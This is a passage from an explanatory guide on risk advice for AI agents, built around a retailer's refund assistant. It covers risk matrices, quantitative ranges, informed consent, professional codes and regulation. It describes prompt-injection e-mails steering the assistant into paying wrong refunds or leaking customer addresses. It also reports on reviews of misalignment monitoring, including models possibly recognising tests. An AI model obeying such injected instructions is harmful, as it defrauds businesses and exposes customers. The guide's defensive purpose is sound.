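In the worst year these assumptions allow, 20 campaigns succeed, which would cost £200,000 with the cap and £8 million without it. If the campaigns were independent and each had a 60% chance of success, this would happen about once in 27,000 years. The true chance could be far higher, because the campaigns all target the same assistant and fraudsters who share a wording that works may all succeed in the same year. A retailer that lost £400,000 would probably switch the assistant off long before the twentieth theft, so £8 million is an outer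 limit, but one or two £400,000 losses might close a small company.

NIST distinguishes between single loss expectancy, which is the loss from one occurrence, and annualised loss expectancy, which is the expected total for a year. Neither gives the loss in the worst year, so the retailer has to work that out separately.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings for likelihood and impact and often colours the result from green to red. Under the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), teams score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A likelihood below 5% or a financial loss below £10,000 scores 1, while a likelihood above 80% or a loss above £1 million scores 5.

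The retailer's chance of at least one successful attack in a year could be anything from 1% to almost 100%, so every likelihood score from 1 to 5 is defensible. The £10,000 loss with the cap just reaches an impact score of 2, and the £400,000 loss without it scores 4. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a total of 2 to 10 with the cap and 4 to 20 without it, so the cap only halves the score even though it divides the loss by 40.

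Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that this kind of problem is common. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes or rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and two people can reach opposite ratings of the same risk.

The government's scoring system allows this last error. Suppose the retailer has a 15% chance of a leak of customer records that costs £900,000. This scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which multiply to 8, and the expected loss is £135,000. The retailer also has an 85% chance of petty refund fraud that costs £12,000. This scores 5 and 2, which multiply to 10, although the expected loss is only £10,200. Going by these scores, the retailer would deal with the fraud first.

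Cox found that risk matrices can lead to decisions worse than random ones when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked this against Canadian data on infections from blood transfusions, which follow that pattern. Their matrix put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the same "low" category. But it ranked the real "low" and "medium" hazards in the right order, and the researchers had to generate extra data points to produce the error Cox predicted. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

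That seems fair for sorting a long list of risks when nobody has time to calculate each one. It is not enough for deciding whether to launch the refund assistant, because the score leaves out most of the cap's benefit.

### Ranges and simulation

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method for estimating risk in monetary terms. Analysts split a risk into how often losses happen and how much each one costs, then split the frequency into how often attackers try and how often they succeed. They normally estimate each part as a range. The retailer's calculation is a simple version of this method.

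NIST also encourages companies to use ranges. In one of its examples, a company's security leaders put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at 50% to 70%, and the loss from a successful attack at $1.7 million to $2.4 million. Multiplying the central estimates, 60% and $2 million, gives an expected loss of $1.2 million if every attack succeeds. NIST suggests presenting this as a range of $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but that range keeps the chance fixed at 60%. If both estimates vary, the range is $850,000 to $1.68 million. Anyone who receives such a range should check which uncertainties it includes.

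Analysts often add a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a value at random from each range, calculates the loss, repeats this many thousands of times and plots the results. This shows how often large losses occur, but the analyst has to decide how likely each value within a range is. If all values in the retailer's ranges are equally likely, the average yearly loss with the cap is about £32,000. If low values are more likely, so that the chance of success is as likely to be between 1% and 2% as between 30% and 60%, and the number of campaigns is weighted in the same way, the average is about £9,000. The retailer has no evidence for choosing between these assumptions, and more runs of the simulation won't provide any.

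NIST recommends several ways to improve the estimates. Experts can practise giving ranges by asking themselves whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies inside. Companies can compare past estimates with what later happened, and vary one estimate at a time to see which affects the result most. At the retailer, the chance of success varies by a factor of 60 and the number of campaigns by a factor of 20, so research money would be best spent on testing the detector.

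The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* supports the guide's quantitative methods and refers readers to the institute's own model for analysing controls. The institute exists to promote FAIR, so its support is to be expected. Such a model may help the retailer describe what the detector is for, but somebody still has to measure how well the detector works.

### Assuming that the control fails

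The retailer can also assume that every campaign gets past the detector. This follows from David C's advice to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with the agent's tools. With 20 campaigns a year at £10,000 each, the retailer can lose at most £200,000 a year in refunds.

That limit still depends on a guess about the number of campaigns. The retailer can avoid the guess by setting a rule that switches the assistant off for the rest of the year after five successful attacks. Refund losses then cannot exceed £50,000, no matter how many people attack the assistant or how skilled they are. But a few successful fraudsters can shut down a service that customers use.

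The limit is only as reliable as the safeguards that enforce it. A fraudster who takes a little each day might never trigger the halt, so an employee also has to compare refunds with returned goods every few days. The limit covers only refunds, not leaks of customer records.

This method is also too cautious when used alone. It treats an assistant that attackers target every hour the same as one that nobody will ever attack. A company that relied only on worst cases would turn down many useful systems and would never buy a detector, because it would assume the detector will fail.

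For the refund assistant, it is best to limit the loss first, because the retailer can check the cap and the halt itself. It can then use ranges to decide whether the remaining risk justifies more spending. If the retailer can afford the worst year with the cap in place, it may not need a precise figure for how well the detector works.

### Are invented ranges false precision?

An experienced manager might object that the retailer has no data and the calculation is made up. The figure of £120,000 looks like a measurement, and people who see it in a report will repeat it without the assumptions. A simulation makes this worse by adding a professional-looking chart. On this view, "we don't know" is more honest. NIST partly agrees, warning that risk analysis without supporting data is "little more than a guess".

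But the retailer still has to decide, and launching the assistant implies some view of how large the loss could be. Writing down the ranges lets other people challenge them. A finance director who thinks 20 campaigns a year is far too low can recalculate with a higher number, which is harder to do with an amber rating on a risk matrix. NIST also quotes IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, which says that calculation with poor data "can provide an improved understanding of the risk" even if the result is uncertain.

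The objection is right about the detector. The retailer's figures cannot show whether it is worth £15,000 a year, because the answer changes with the guesses. The figures do support the cap, which divides the loss by 40 whatever the other true values are, provided that the two costs per success are about right. An adviser can test each conclusion by changing the inputs, and should drop any that depends on a number nobody can defend.

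The true values may also lie outside the ranges. If somebody publishes a wording that works, the retailer might face 200 campaigns in a year instead of 20. At a 60% chance of success, the expected loss with the cap would be £1.2 million, ten times the top of the original range. This strongly supports the rule that switches the assistant off after five successful attacks, because that limit does not depend on the number of campaigns.

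Testing can narrow the ranges. Suppose the retailer hires 20 skilled people to attack the assistant separately, lets them adapt their attacks, and none of them succeeds. If each attacker's true chance of success were 14%, all 20 would fail only about 5% of the time. The retailer could reasonably lower the top of its range from 60% to 14%, which cuts the highest expected loss with the cap from £120,000 to £28,000. This holds only if the testers are at least as skilled and persistent as the real attackers, and only until the supplier changes the model.

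## What informed risk advice contains

The retailer's adviser now has a cap that works, a detector of unknown effectiveness and a set of ranges. The head of customer service, who has to decide, has seen none of this. Informed risk advice lets a risk owner understand the options, the risk that would remain with each, and how good the evidence is. An adviser can assess the risk correctly and still fail to give such advice, for instance by sending a forty-page test report the day before launch.

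### Warnings, vetoes, sign-offs and sales cases

A risk owner who receives a warning learns that something bad could happen. For example, the head of customer service may learn that practitioners rank prompt injection first among the risks of language models, but cannot tell from this whether to cancel the assistant, buy a better detector or lower the refund cap.

An adviser who can veto a launch is making the decision. Some companies give their security team this power, and the team must then answer for the cost of the projects it stops as well as for the attacks it prevents. An adviser without a veto can get much the same result by setting a condition that nobody could meet, such as proof that no e-mail will ever fool an AI assistant.

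A compliance sign-off records that a system meets a list of requirements. As with the certificates discussed earlier, two assistants can meet the same list and leave a business with very different risks.

A sales case presents the evidence in favour of a purchase. Suppliers write sales cases openly, but a project team that badly wants approval may write one without noticing. David C tells businesses to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer sellers who understand how their product reduces it. A document is probably a sales case if it contains nothing the writer would rather have left out.

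### Informed consent as a model

In medicine, too, one person knows the risks and another has to decide. Ethicists usually describe a patient's informed consent as having four parts, and advice to a business can fail on any of them.

- *Disclosure.* The doctor explains the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, including no treatment. The retailer's adviser fails here by leaving out that only the seller has tested the detector.
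- *Understanding.* Doctors can check this by asking patients to explain the plan in their own words. The adviser could ask the head of customer service what happens if the detector misses an e-mail. If the answer is "it won't, that's why we bought it", the advice has not worked yet.
- *Freedom to choose.* A patient must not be under pressure to agree. If the retailer calls in the adviser a week before launch, when it has already signed the contract and reassigned the refund team, refusal is hardly a real option.
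- *Authority to decide.* The patient must be capable of making the decision, or someone else must have the legal authority to make it. A project manager may understand the advice perfectly and still have no authority to put customers' addresses at risk.

Unlike a patient, who mostly accepts risks to their own body, the head of customer service accepts risks on behalf of thousands of customers who don't know that the assistant exists. Those customers have not consented, however well the adviser informs the head of customer service. A parent who consents for a child is a closer match, but a parent is supposed to consider only the child's interests, whereas the retailer saves wages by exposing its customers to the risk. The adviser should therefore list harms to customers separately from harms to the company, because otherwise a leak of customers' addresses may appear only as a small sum for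 "reputational damage".

A surgeon can often quote a complication rate from thousands of similar operations. The adviser has no such rate for the detector and must disclose that too. An operation also happens once, while the assistant runs every day and changes whenever the supplier updates the model, so the risk owner's understanding may be wrong within months.

### What the adviser has to cover

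The advice should compare the options the retailer can choose between, rather than address only whether the assistant is secure. The retailer can let the assistant pay refunds, let it draft refunds for employees to approve, or leave the work to employees. Not using AI has risks too, since tired employees also pay dishonest customers, and the adviser should describe those risks as carefully as the others.

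Informed risk advice names the events that could happen, such as a refund to the wrong person or a leaked address, and the people they would harm.

Informed risk advice distinguishes controls that make an attack less likely to succeed from those that limit the loss when one does. A risk owner who can't tell which is which may remove a refund cap because the company now has an attack detector.

*Who tested each control, and how.* Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model's behaviour). Anthropic also warned that seemingly minor choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, can change the results. The adviser should therefore pass on the main details of the test report that the retailer requested from its supplier, rather than say only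 that the control was tested.

*The range of residual risk.* If the evidence supports only a wide range, the adviser should give that range. If the evidence doesn't support any range, the adviser should say so.

Informed risk advice describes the worst credible case. For an AI agent, the adviser starts from David C's assumption that an attacker can use all of the agent's tools, then counts only the limits that somebody has checked. A credible case can include a detector missing an e-mail, but not a chain of five unlikely failures.

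Informed risk advice lists what could change it, such as a new model, a new tool, a published attack or the result of an independent test. Without this list, the head of customer service won't know when to ask for advice again.

Most risk owners will also want a recommendation, and the adviser should normally give one. It should be in its own sentence, separate from the facts, so that a risk owner who weighs the trade-offs differently can reject it and still use the rest of the advice.

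### Two notes about the refund assistant

Here is a note of a kind that busy advisers often write:

> Security review of AI refund assistant complete. Guardrails in place. Supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Residual risk: medium. No objection to launch.

A better one takes about 160 words:

> You are deciding whether the assistant may pay refunds itself. The alternatives are that it drafts refunds and replies for employees to approve, or that employees carry on without it. A malicious e-mail could make it pay wrong refunds or reveal customers' names and addresses, which would expose them to fraud. The payment system caps refunds and halts them at a daily limit, and both controls worked when we tested them on Monday. The detector blocks some malicious e-mails, but only its seller has tested it, so we don't know how many it misses. Average refund losses could be from £100 to £50,000 a year.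 If staff check refunds twice a week, £50,000 is also the most we could lose in a year, because we switch the assistant off after five successful attacks. In the worst credible case, 2,000 customers' details would leak overnight, and we can't say how likely this is. Until independent testers have attacked the assistant, I would let it only draft refunds and replies. Their results, a new model or a new tool could change this advice.

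The refund figures come from the earlier calculation that includes the rule for switching the assistant off. The leak figure assumes that the assistant is allowed to look up 200 orders an hour and that nobody monitors it for ten hours overnight.

| Poor note | Good note | What the head of customer service gains |
|---|---|---|
| "Security review … complete" | The decision and two alternatives | A cheaper and safer option to consider, the drafts |
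| "Guardrails in place" | Two limits that work and a detector of unknown strength | A reason to rely on the limits and not on the detector |
| "Supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001" | Nothing | No temptation to mistake orderly management for resistance to attack |
| "Residual risk: medium" | A range, a maximum, and a leak of unknown likelihood | A sum to compare with the wages saved, and a separate question about customers |
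| "No objection to launch" | A recommendation and what could change it | Grounds for disagreeing, and a reason to ask again later |

"Guardrails" can mean anything from a sentence in the prompt to a hard limit in the payment system, and "in place" means that somebody installed them. A risk rating of "medium" is worse, because it can't turn out to be wrong. The adviser can defend it whether nothing happens or the customer records leak.

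The good note is still short, but it takes far more work. Somebody has to try to exceed the refund cap, ask the detector's seller for a test report and find out how many orders the assistant may look up. The adviser can attach the details for anyone who wants to check them. The note leaves out much that the head of customer service doesn't need to know to decide, such as how the detector works.

### How people read words and numbers

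Suppose the adviser had written that a leak was "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses such phrases and publishes a table of the probabilities they stand for. "Very likely", for example, means more than 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the phrases as the IPCC intends.

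*Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes an experiment in which participants read sentences from an IPCC report containing phrases such as "very likely" and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. One group had no guidance, another could look at the IPCC's table defining the phrases whenever they liked, and two more saw a range of numbers beside the phrase in every sentence. People generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing numbers in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the intended ones and helped them tell the phrases apart.

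The researchers later found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu wanted the IPCC to print the numbers alongside the words. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma, of the news site SciDev.Net, that without them readers would underestimate how likely some events were and how severe some consequences would be.

When an adviser writes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, a reader may take it to mean 15%. A glossary at the back of the report is a poor remedy because readers have to look for it. It is better to write "very unlikely (less than 1 in 100 this year)" each time, provided the adviser has a basis for the number.

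Most of these participants were members of the public reading about the climate, and their own views influenced their answers. Managers might do better with a topic they care about less. But people who handle uncertain judgements for a living also have some trouble with standard phrases. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) based the range for each phrase on what people take it to mean. Participants understood the resulting word lists better than the lists used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence bodies. A company that insists on words could copy the method on a small scale by asking its managers what "unlikely" means to them before defining it.

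Giving a wide range may harm an adviser's credibility less than many advisers fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts on topics such as immigration and global warming, presented as a number alone, a number with a numerical range, or a number described in words as uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

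*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) found much the same with 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a range around a Covid-19 statistic may have slightly reduced their trust in the number, but it did not affect their trust in the source. False certainty may do more harm. Anne Marthe van der Bles warns in a Nuffield Foundation account, *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, that people may react badly if they end up feeling misled.

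These results are encouraging for an adviser but not conclusive. The ranges in the experiments accompanied official statistics and scientific measurements. The retailer's ranges rest largely on judgement, and a range from £100 to £50,000 spans a factor of 500, so the head of customer service could reasonably trust it less. The experiments also mainly measured trust, so they do not show that people who see a range make better decisions.

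### When each side thinks the other has decided

Clear numbers are of little use if people disagree about who should act on them. Research used in the UK NCSC's guidance for security chiefs on talking to boards found that security chiefs often thought the board was accountable for cyber risk, while board members often thought the security chief was.

"Risk medium, no objection" adds to this confusion. The adviser believes they have passed the decision on, while the board believes an expert has approved the assistant. If there is a leak later, both are surprised to learn that nobody accepted the risk. The good note therefore opens with "You are deciding" and describes the harm in pounds and customers, which any director can question, whereas few would feel able to question an attack success rate.

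### A low rating can rest on different things

Some of the most detailed risk ratings for AI come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Such harm would be far more serious than a wrongly paid refund, but the report's reader is in a similar position to the head of customer service, because both rely on a judgement about a system they can't inspect.

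METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

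So the company and its reviewers could agree that the risk is low but disagree about what to expect next. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low when the company puts a more capable model behind them, but a rating that depends on the models being unable to do much damage may be out of date with the next model. METR had already relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and developers are working hard to make models more capable.

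The same thing can happen at the retailer. An assistant that only drafts replies might be rated "low" because it has no refund tool, but somebody may give it one next month without telling the adviser. A "low" rating that depends on the refund cap would still hold if the model were replaced, but not if the cap were raised. A risk owner who knows what the rating depends on can see which changes matter.

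Anthropic's report sets out much of its reasoning in numbered claims and includes a section on limitations, so readers can find specific points to dispute. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed, but four supporting claims use the weaker terms "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger phrase only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Layers of filters can also all fail for the same reason.

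A risk rating can also depend on a control that is not running. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated one category of chemical and biological risk as more serious in retrospect, after finding a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low. But it did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A risk owner told only that an outside reviewer agreed with the rating would miss the more useful finding, that the evidence for it was inadequate.

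The August report again covered automated research, and this time the problem involved a threshold. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

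An adviser to the retailer could do something similar by saying that expected losses are below its £50,000 limit when the estimate is £49,000 and half guesswork. The statement is accurate, but it would reassure the head of customer service more than the evidence justifies.

METR was also open about its own position. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Any adviser can likewise disclose in two sentences what they had access to, who paid them, and who could change the text. An employee whose manager wants the assistant launched has as much reason to do this as an outside consultant.

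### "Just give us one number"

A board may have to review forty risks in an afternoon. Directors reasonably complain that they can't compare forty ranges, and that an adviser who won't give a single number leaves the difficult judgment to them.

Sometimes the adviser can give only the maximum loss. If the assistant would save the retailer £200,000 a year in wages and refund fraud can't cost more than £50,000, refund fraud alone wouldn't change the decision at any value in the range. The adviser can give the rest of the range to anyone who asks.

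The middle of the range is a poor figure to give the board because, like the averages from the simulation, it depends on assumptions that the retailer has no evidence for. A board that saw only that figure would wrongly think it had learned something about the risk.

The leak should not be added to the refund losses, because its likelihood is unknown and most of the harm falls on customers. Including it would mean inventing both a probability and a price for other people's safety. The board can still have a single line: "At most £50,000 in refunds if the cap, shutdown rule and twice-weekly checks hold; likelihood of a customer data leak unknown." A director can read that in a few seconds and see where to ask questions.

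### Do advisers exaggerate to protect themselves?

Managers often suspect that security advisers overstate danger, and advisers do have some incentive to. A company blames its adviser for a breach but rarely for a useful product that it never launched. If the adviser calls everything high risk, nobody can later complain that there was no warning. Managers then learn to discount the adviser's warnings, probably including the serious ones.

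Advisers also face pressure to understate risk. A consultant wants to be hired again, and an in-house adviser may not want a reputation for blocking projects. Rating a risk "medium" is a comfortable response to pressure in either direction, which may be partly why advisers do it.

Specific advice is harder to slant in either direction because the company can check it. If an adviser writes that refund losses could be as high as £50,000, the company can compare that estimate with its actual losses a year later. The adviser should also include the downsides of caution in the note. If employees have to approve every draft, the retailer keeps paying most of their wages, and customers wait longer for their money.

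Advisers can use disclosure to protect themselves. A long consent form that lists every conceivable complication can seem written for the hospital's lawyers. A security report with 80 findings, all marked "high" or "medium", works similarly, because the adviser can later point to whichever finding turned out to matter. A risk owner who suspects this can ask the adviser which three findings they would fix first and what evidence would have led them to rate the risk as low. An adviser who can't answer the second question probably didn't base the rating on evidence.

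## Where the duty to advise comes from

An adviser can write "No objection to launch" in a minute, while the better note to the head of customer service takes days of work. Whether the adviser owes the retailer that work depends partly on morality and partly on professional rules and law. The moral argument applies to almost every adviser, but each code or statute covers only some.

### The argument from reliance

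1. The business relies on the adviser to know how well its security controls work.
2. It cannot check those controls itself.
3. The decision to launch belongs to the business.
4. If the adviser keeps quiet about a weak or untested control, or gives false comfort, the risk owner decides without a fact that could have changed the decision. To that extent the adviser has made the decision instead.
5. The adviser therefore owes the risk owner the truth about such controls.

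Businesses normally rely on advisers in this way. NCSC's *Board level cyber discussions communicating clearly* assumes that most directors lack in-depth security knowledge and makes bridging that gap part of the security professional's job. A job profile from UK Government Security likewise calls for advice that lets risk owners make "well-informed and auditable decisions". Reliance creates a duty because the adviser invites it by accepting payment for advice. A programmer who shops at the retailer and happens to know that its detector is weak has not done so, and would be doing the retailer a favour by writing in.

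Some businesses rely less on advisers. A bank with its own testers may want only a second opinion from a consultant, and would probably notice a missing test report. The consultant still owes the bank the truth, but withholding it would do less damage than at a small retailer.

The premise that a business cannot check its controls holds for the retailer's detector but not for its refund cap. Often the adviser can't test the detector either, so with an immature control like this, the adviser mostly owes the business the truth about the evidence. The adviser knows that adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, that the seller's figures come from a fixed list of attacks, and roughly what an independent test would involve.

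The retailer pays its adviser to object, so the head of customer service will reasonably take silence as approval. The adviser's silence can therefore amount to a lie, though silence between strangers usually doesn't. The head of customer service might have launched the assistant anyway, in which case the silence made no difference to the loss, but the adviser could not have known that when choosing to stay quiet.

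The argument does not require the adviser to predict attacks correctly or let the adviser veto the business's decision. It establishes a duty only to the business, because the customers whose addresses might leak have never heard of the adviser and do not rely on the advice. A duty to them needs another basis, such as the ordinary duty not to help expose people to harm.

### If the board never asked

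Directors who have never heard of adaptive attacks cannot ask about them, so a duty that began only when somebody asked would leave out those who most need advice. Suppose the head of customer service asks only whether the assistant meets the rules for card payments. An adviser who knows that only the seller has tested the detector should answer the question and add a sentence saying so.

The adviser can't volunteer every fact without obscuring the important ones. A reasonable rule is to volunteer any fact that could change the decision or its conditions. Under this rule, the adviser would mention that a detector is untested if the assistant can pay refunds, but probably wouldn't mention an outdated program on a spare computer.

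A board that would rather not hear the details may leave the decision to a manager, and the adviser then owes the advice to that manager. If the board only makes a general request to "keep it simple", the adviser must still mention a serious weakness, because the directors who asked did not know what they would be missing.

### Junior staff and outside consultants

Suppose a junior analyst at the retailer finds wording that gets past the detector. The analyst has no access to the board and may have misunderstood the result. The analyst meets the duty by giving a manager an accurate written account, including any doubts, and the manager then has to pass it on. If the manager changes the finding to "no issues" and leaves the analyst's name on it, the analyst has a reason to object, because readers will rely on a false finding that appears to be the analyst's.

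An outside consultant's contract limits what the consultant has to investigate. A consultant hired to test the retailer's website has no duty to test the refund assistant as well. But if the consultant learns during that work that anyone can raise the refund cap through the website, the consultant should tell the retailer, even though the contract doesn't cover refunds.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the consultant may know that the same detector failed at another client. CIISec's *Code of Conduct and Ethics* (2025), the code of the UK's Chartered Institute of Information Security, forbids members to disclose confidential information without proper authority unless they have a legal or professional duty to. The consultant can't simply tell the retailer about the failure, but can decline to vouch for the detector, point to published research on similar products and recommend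 an independent test. This gives the retailer most of what it needs without revealing what happened at the other client.

### When the supplier withholds the evidence

If the supplier refuses to share its test report, the adviser cannot conclude that the detector is weak, because the supplier may be afraid of helping attackers or competitors. The adviser should tell the head of customer service about the refusal, and should not write "tested by the supplier", which would imply that someone had seen the results. The retailer can then ask to see the report under a confidentiality agreement, pay for its own test, or launch the assistant without letting it pay refunds.

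Suppliers have duties too. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Guiding Ethical Principles for Cyber Security Professionals* (2021) include not misrepresenting what a product does. A supplier that claims to "stop" prompt injection may break that principle, but saying nothing about its tests probably does not. ETSI's standard goes further by requiring suppliers to disclose unresolved threats, but it binds only those that adopt it.

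### What the professional codes require

ISC2 certifies security professionals and has more than 265,000 members and associates. Its *Code of Ethics* binds everyone it certifies. The code's four mandatory canons require members to protect society, act honestly and legally, serve their employers and clients diligently and competently, and advance the profession. A panel of other members can recommend action against anyone who breaks the code intentionally or knowingly, and that person may lose their certification, but this does not apply to an adviser who carelessly overlooks a weak control.

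The canons don't mention weak controls or risk owners. Infosec Institute's *The ISC2 code of ethics*, a training company's guide, reports that further guidance from ISC2 warns members against unnecessary alarm and "unwarranted comfort". The guide also ranks the canons, with society first and service to employers and clients third. Unlike the argument from reliance, that ranking includes a duty to people outside the business, such as the retailer's customers.

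In February 2026 ISC2 supplemented its older code with a more detailed *Code of Professional Conduct*. The new code tells professionals never to conceal risks, and to communicate them clearly, escalate concerns and document decisions. It mentions AI only in general terms, as one of several technologies that need proper governance.

ISC2's *Practice Guides*, published that July, come closest to describing the duty in this case. They recommend explaining the risks of new technologies so that a business can make informed decisions, and promptly disclosing any limitations in findings. They discourage assuming that new tools are secure by default, overlooking risks from suppliers, and banning a technology outright when the business could manage the risk. The guides are examples for reflection and discussion, so an adviser who ignored one would not automatically breach the mandatory code.

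In the UK, CIISec requires its members to report their findings fully and accurately, to speak up when systems lack adequate protection, and not to let others unduly influence their judgement. A member who wrote "guardrails in place" knowing that nobody independent had tested them would find it hard to defend that wording under the first rule. Penalties range from a warning to loss of membership for repeated or intentional breaches.

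The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for the profession, asks practitioners to report risks responsibly and not to make or endorse "false or unjustified statements". An adviser who calls a detector effective without grounds has made an unjustified statement, even if the claim turns out to be true. Under the Council's *Standard for Professional Competence & Commitment* (2023), people on its register must also consider the interests of those their work affects, and the Council can remove anyone who breaches its code of ethics.

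Few people are on that register. Cyber Exchange's *UKCSC Focus Group* (2025) reports that the principles bound just over 800 professionals when the Council began reviewing them that summer. Henneker (2025), in *Why professionalism matters for cybersecurity*, calls the field "a mainly unregulated profession". Henneker is the Council's chief operating officer and has an interest in more people registering, but the description is accurate. Anyone in the UK can set up as a security consultant without joining a professional body, and consultants who lose a membership can keep working.

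### Written reports to the board in the United States

Two American regulations require a named person to report on security in writing, whether or not the board asks. New York State's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.4*, usually cited as 23 NYCRR 500.4, covers banks, insurers and other businesses that the state's financial regulator licenses, with an exemption for small ones. The chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the company's security programme, must report to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year. The report has to cover, where applicable:

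- the confidentiality of non-public information and the security of the company's systems;
- security policies and procedures;
- material cybersecurity risks;
- the overall effectiveness of the security programme;
- material cybersecurity events during the period;
- plans for fixing material inadequacies.

An untested detector on an assistant that pays claims could well be a material risk at an insurer, but a CISO could comply by submitting a long report on the whole programme that barely mentions it. If the insurer launched the assistant in February and the report came out in December, the advice would arrive ten months late. Since the November 2023 amendments, the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* (2017) have partly dealt with this by also requiring timely reports on material issues, including significant changes to the programme. The CISO and the company's top executive must also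 certify each year that the company materially complied, or acknowledge in writing that it did not. A company that uses an outside CISO remains responsible for compliance.

New York's financial regulator published guidance on AI and cybersecurity in October 2024. It explains how existing rules apply to AI and states that it adds no new requirements.

The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), applies its Safeguards Rule to financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) added a duty to report to boards, which took effect in June 2023. The "Qualified Individual" who runs the security programme must report to the board in writing at least once a year. According to National Law Review, the rule sets no minimum education, experience or certification for this person.

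The FTC's list of required contents is closer to what a risk owner needs than New York's. The report must describe the state of the programme and cover material matters such as risk assessment, decisions about controls, service providers, test results and recommended changes. A Qualified Individual who knows that an important AI control is untested would find it hard to report test results honestly without saying so. Businesses that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers don't have to produce the report.

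### Management duties in Europe

European rules mostly begin with directors' duties. NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations. Under Article 20, member states must ensure that managers approve an organisation's security measures, oversee how it carries them out, and can be held liable for breaches of the rules. Managers must also take training to identify risks and assess security practices. The directive works through national laws, so the details differ between countries. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a proposal to amend NIS2 was still going through the EU's legislative process.

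DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied directly to banks, insurers and similar firms since January 2025. Article 5 gives management ultimate responsibility for technology risk. It also requires firms to have channels for informing management about arrangements with technology suppliers, planned material changes to those arrangements, and major incidents. Article 13 requires senior technology staff to report to management at least yearly on lessons from tests and incidents, and to make recommendations.

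Under Article 20 of NIS2, directors have to approve security measures and may be liable if those measures are inadequate. Bad advice therefore puts them at greater risk, which gives them a strong reason to ask who tested a measure. The article does not require advisers to say anything. DORA's Article 13 is closer to a duty to advise, although it covers technology in general and applies only in finance.

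The UK relies more on voluntary measures. Under the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), boards should agree which senior person owns each security risk and gain assurance that the company manages those risks as part of its wider risk management. The code is for boards of medium and large organisations, according to techUK's *Government publishes Cyber Governance Code of Practice*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes it as voluntary guidance, like the government's codes on AI and software security. Companies can also choose to sign the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026), launched in July, which commits them to carry out every action in the code. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in May, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

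### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main security rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, for example in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

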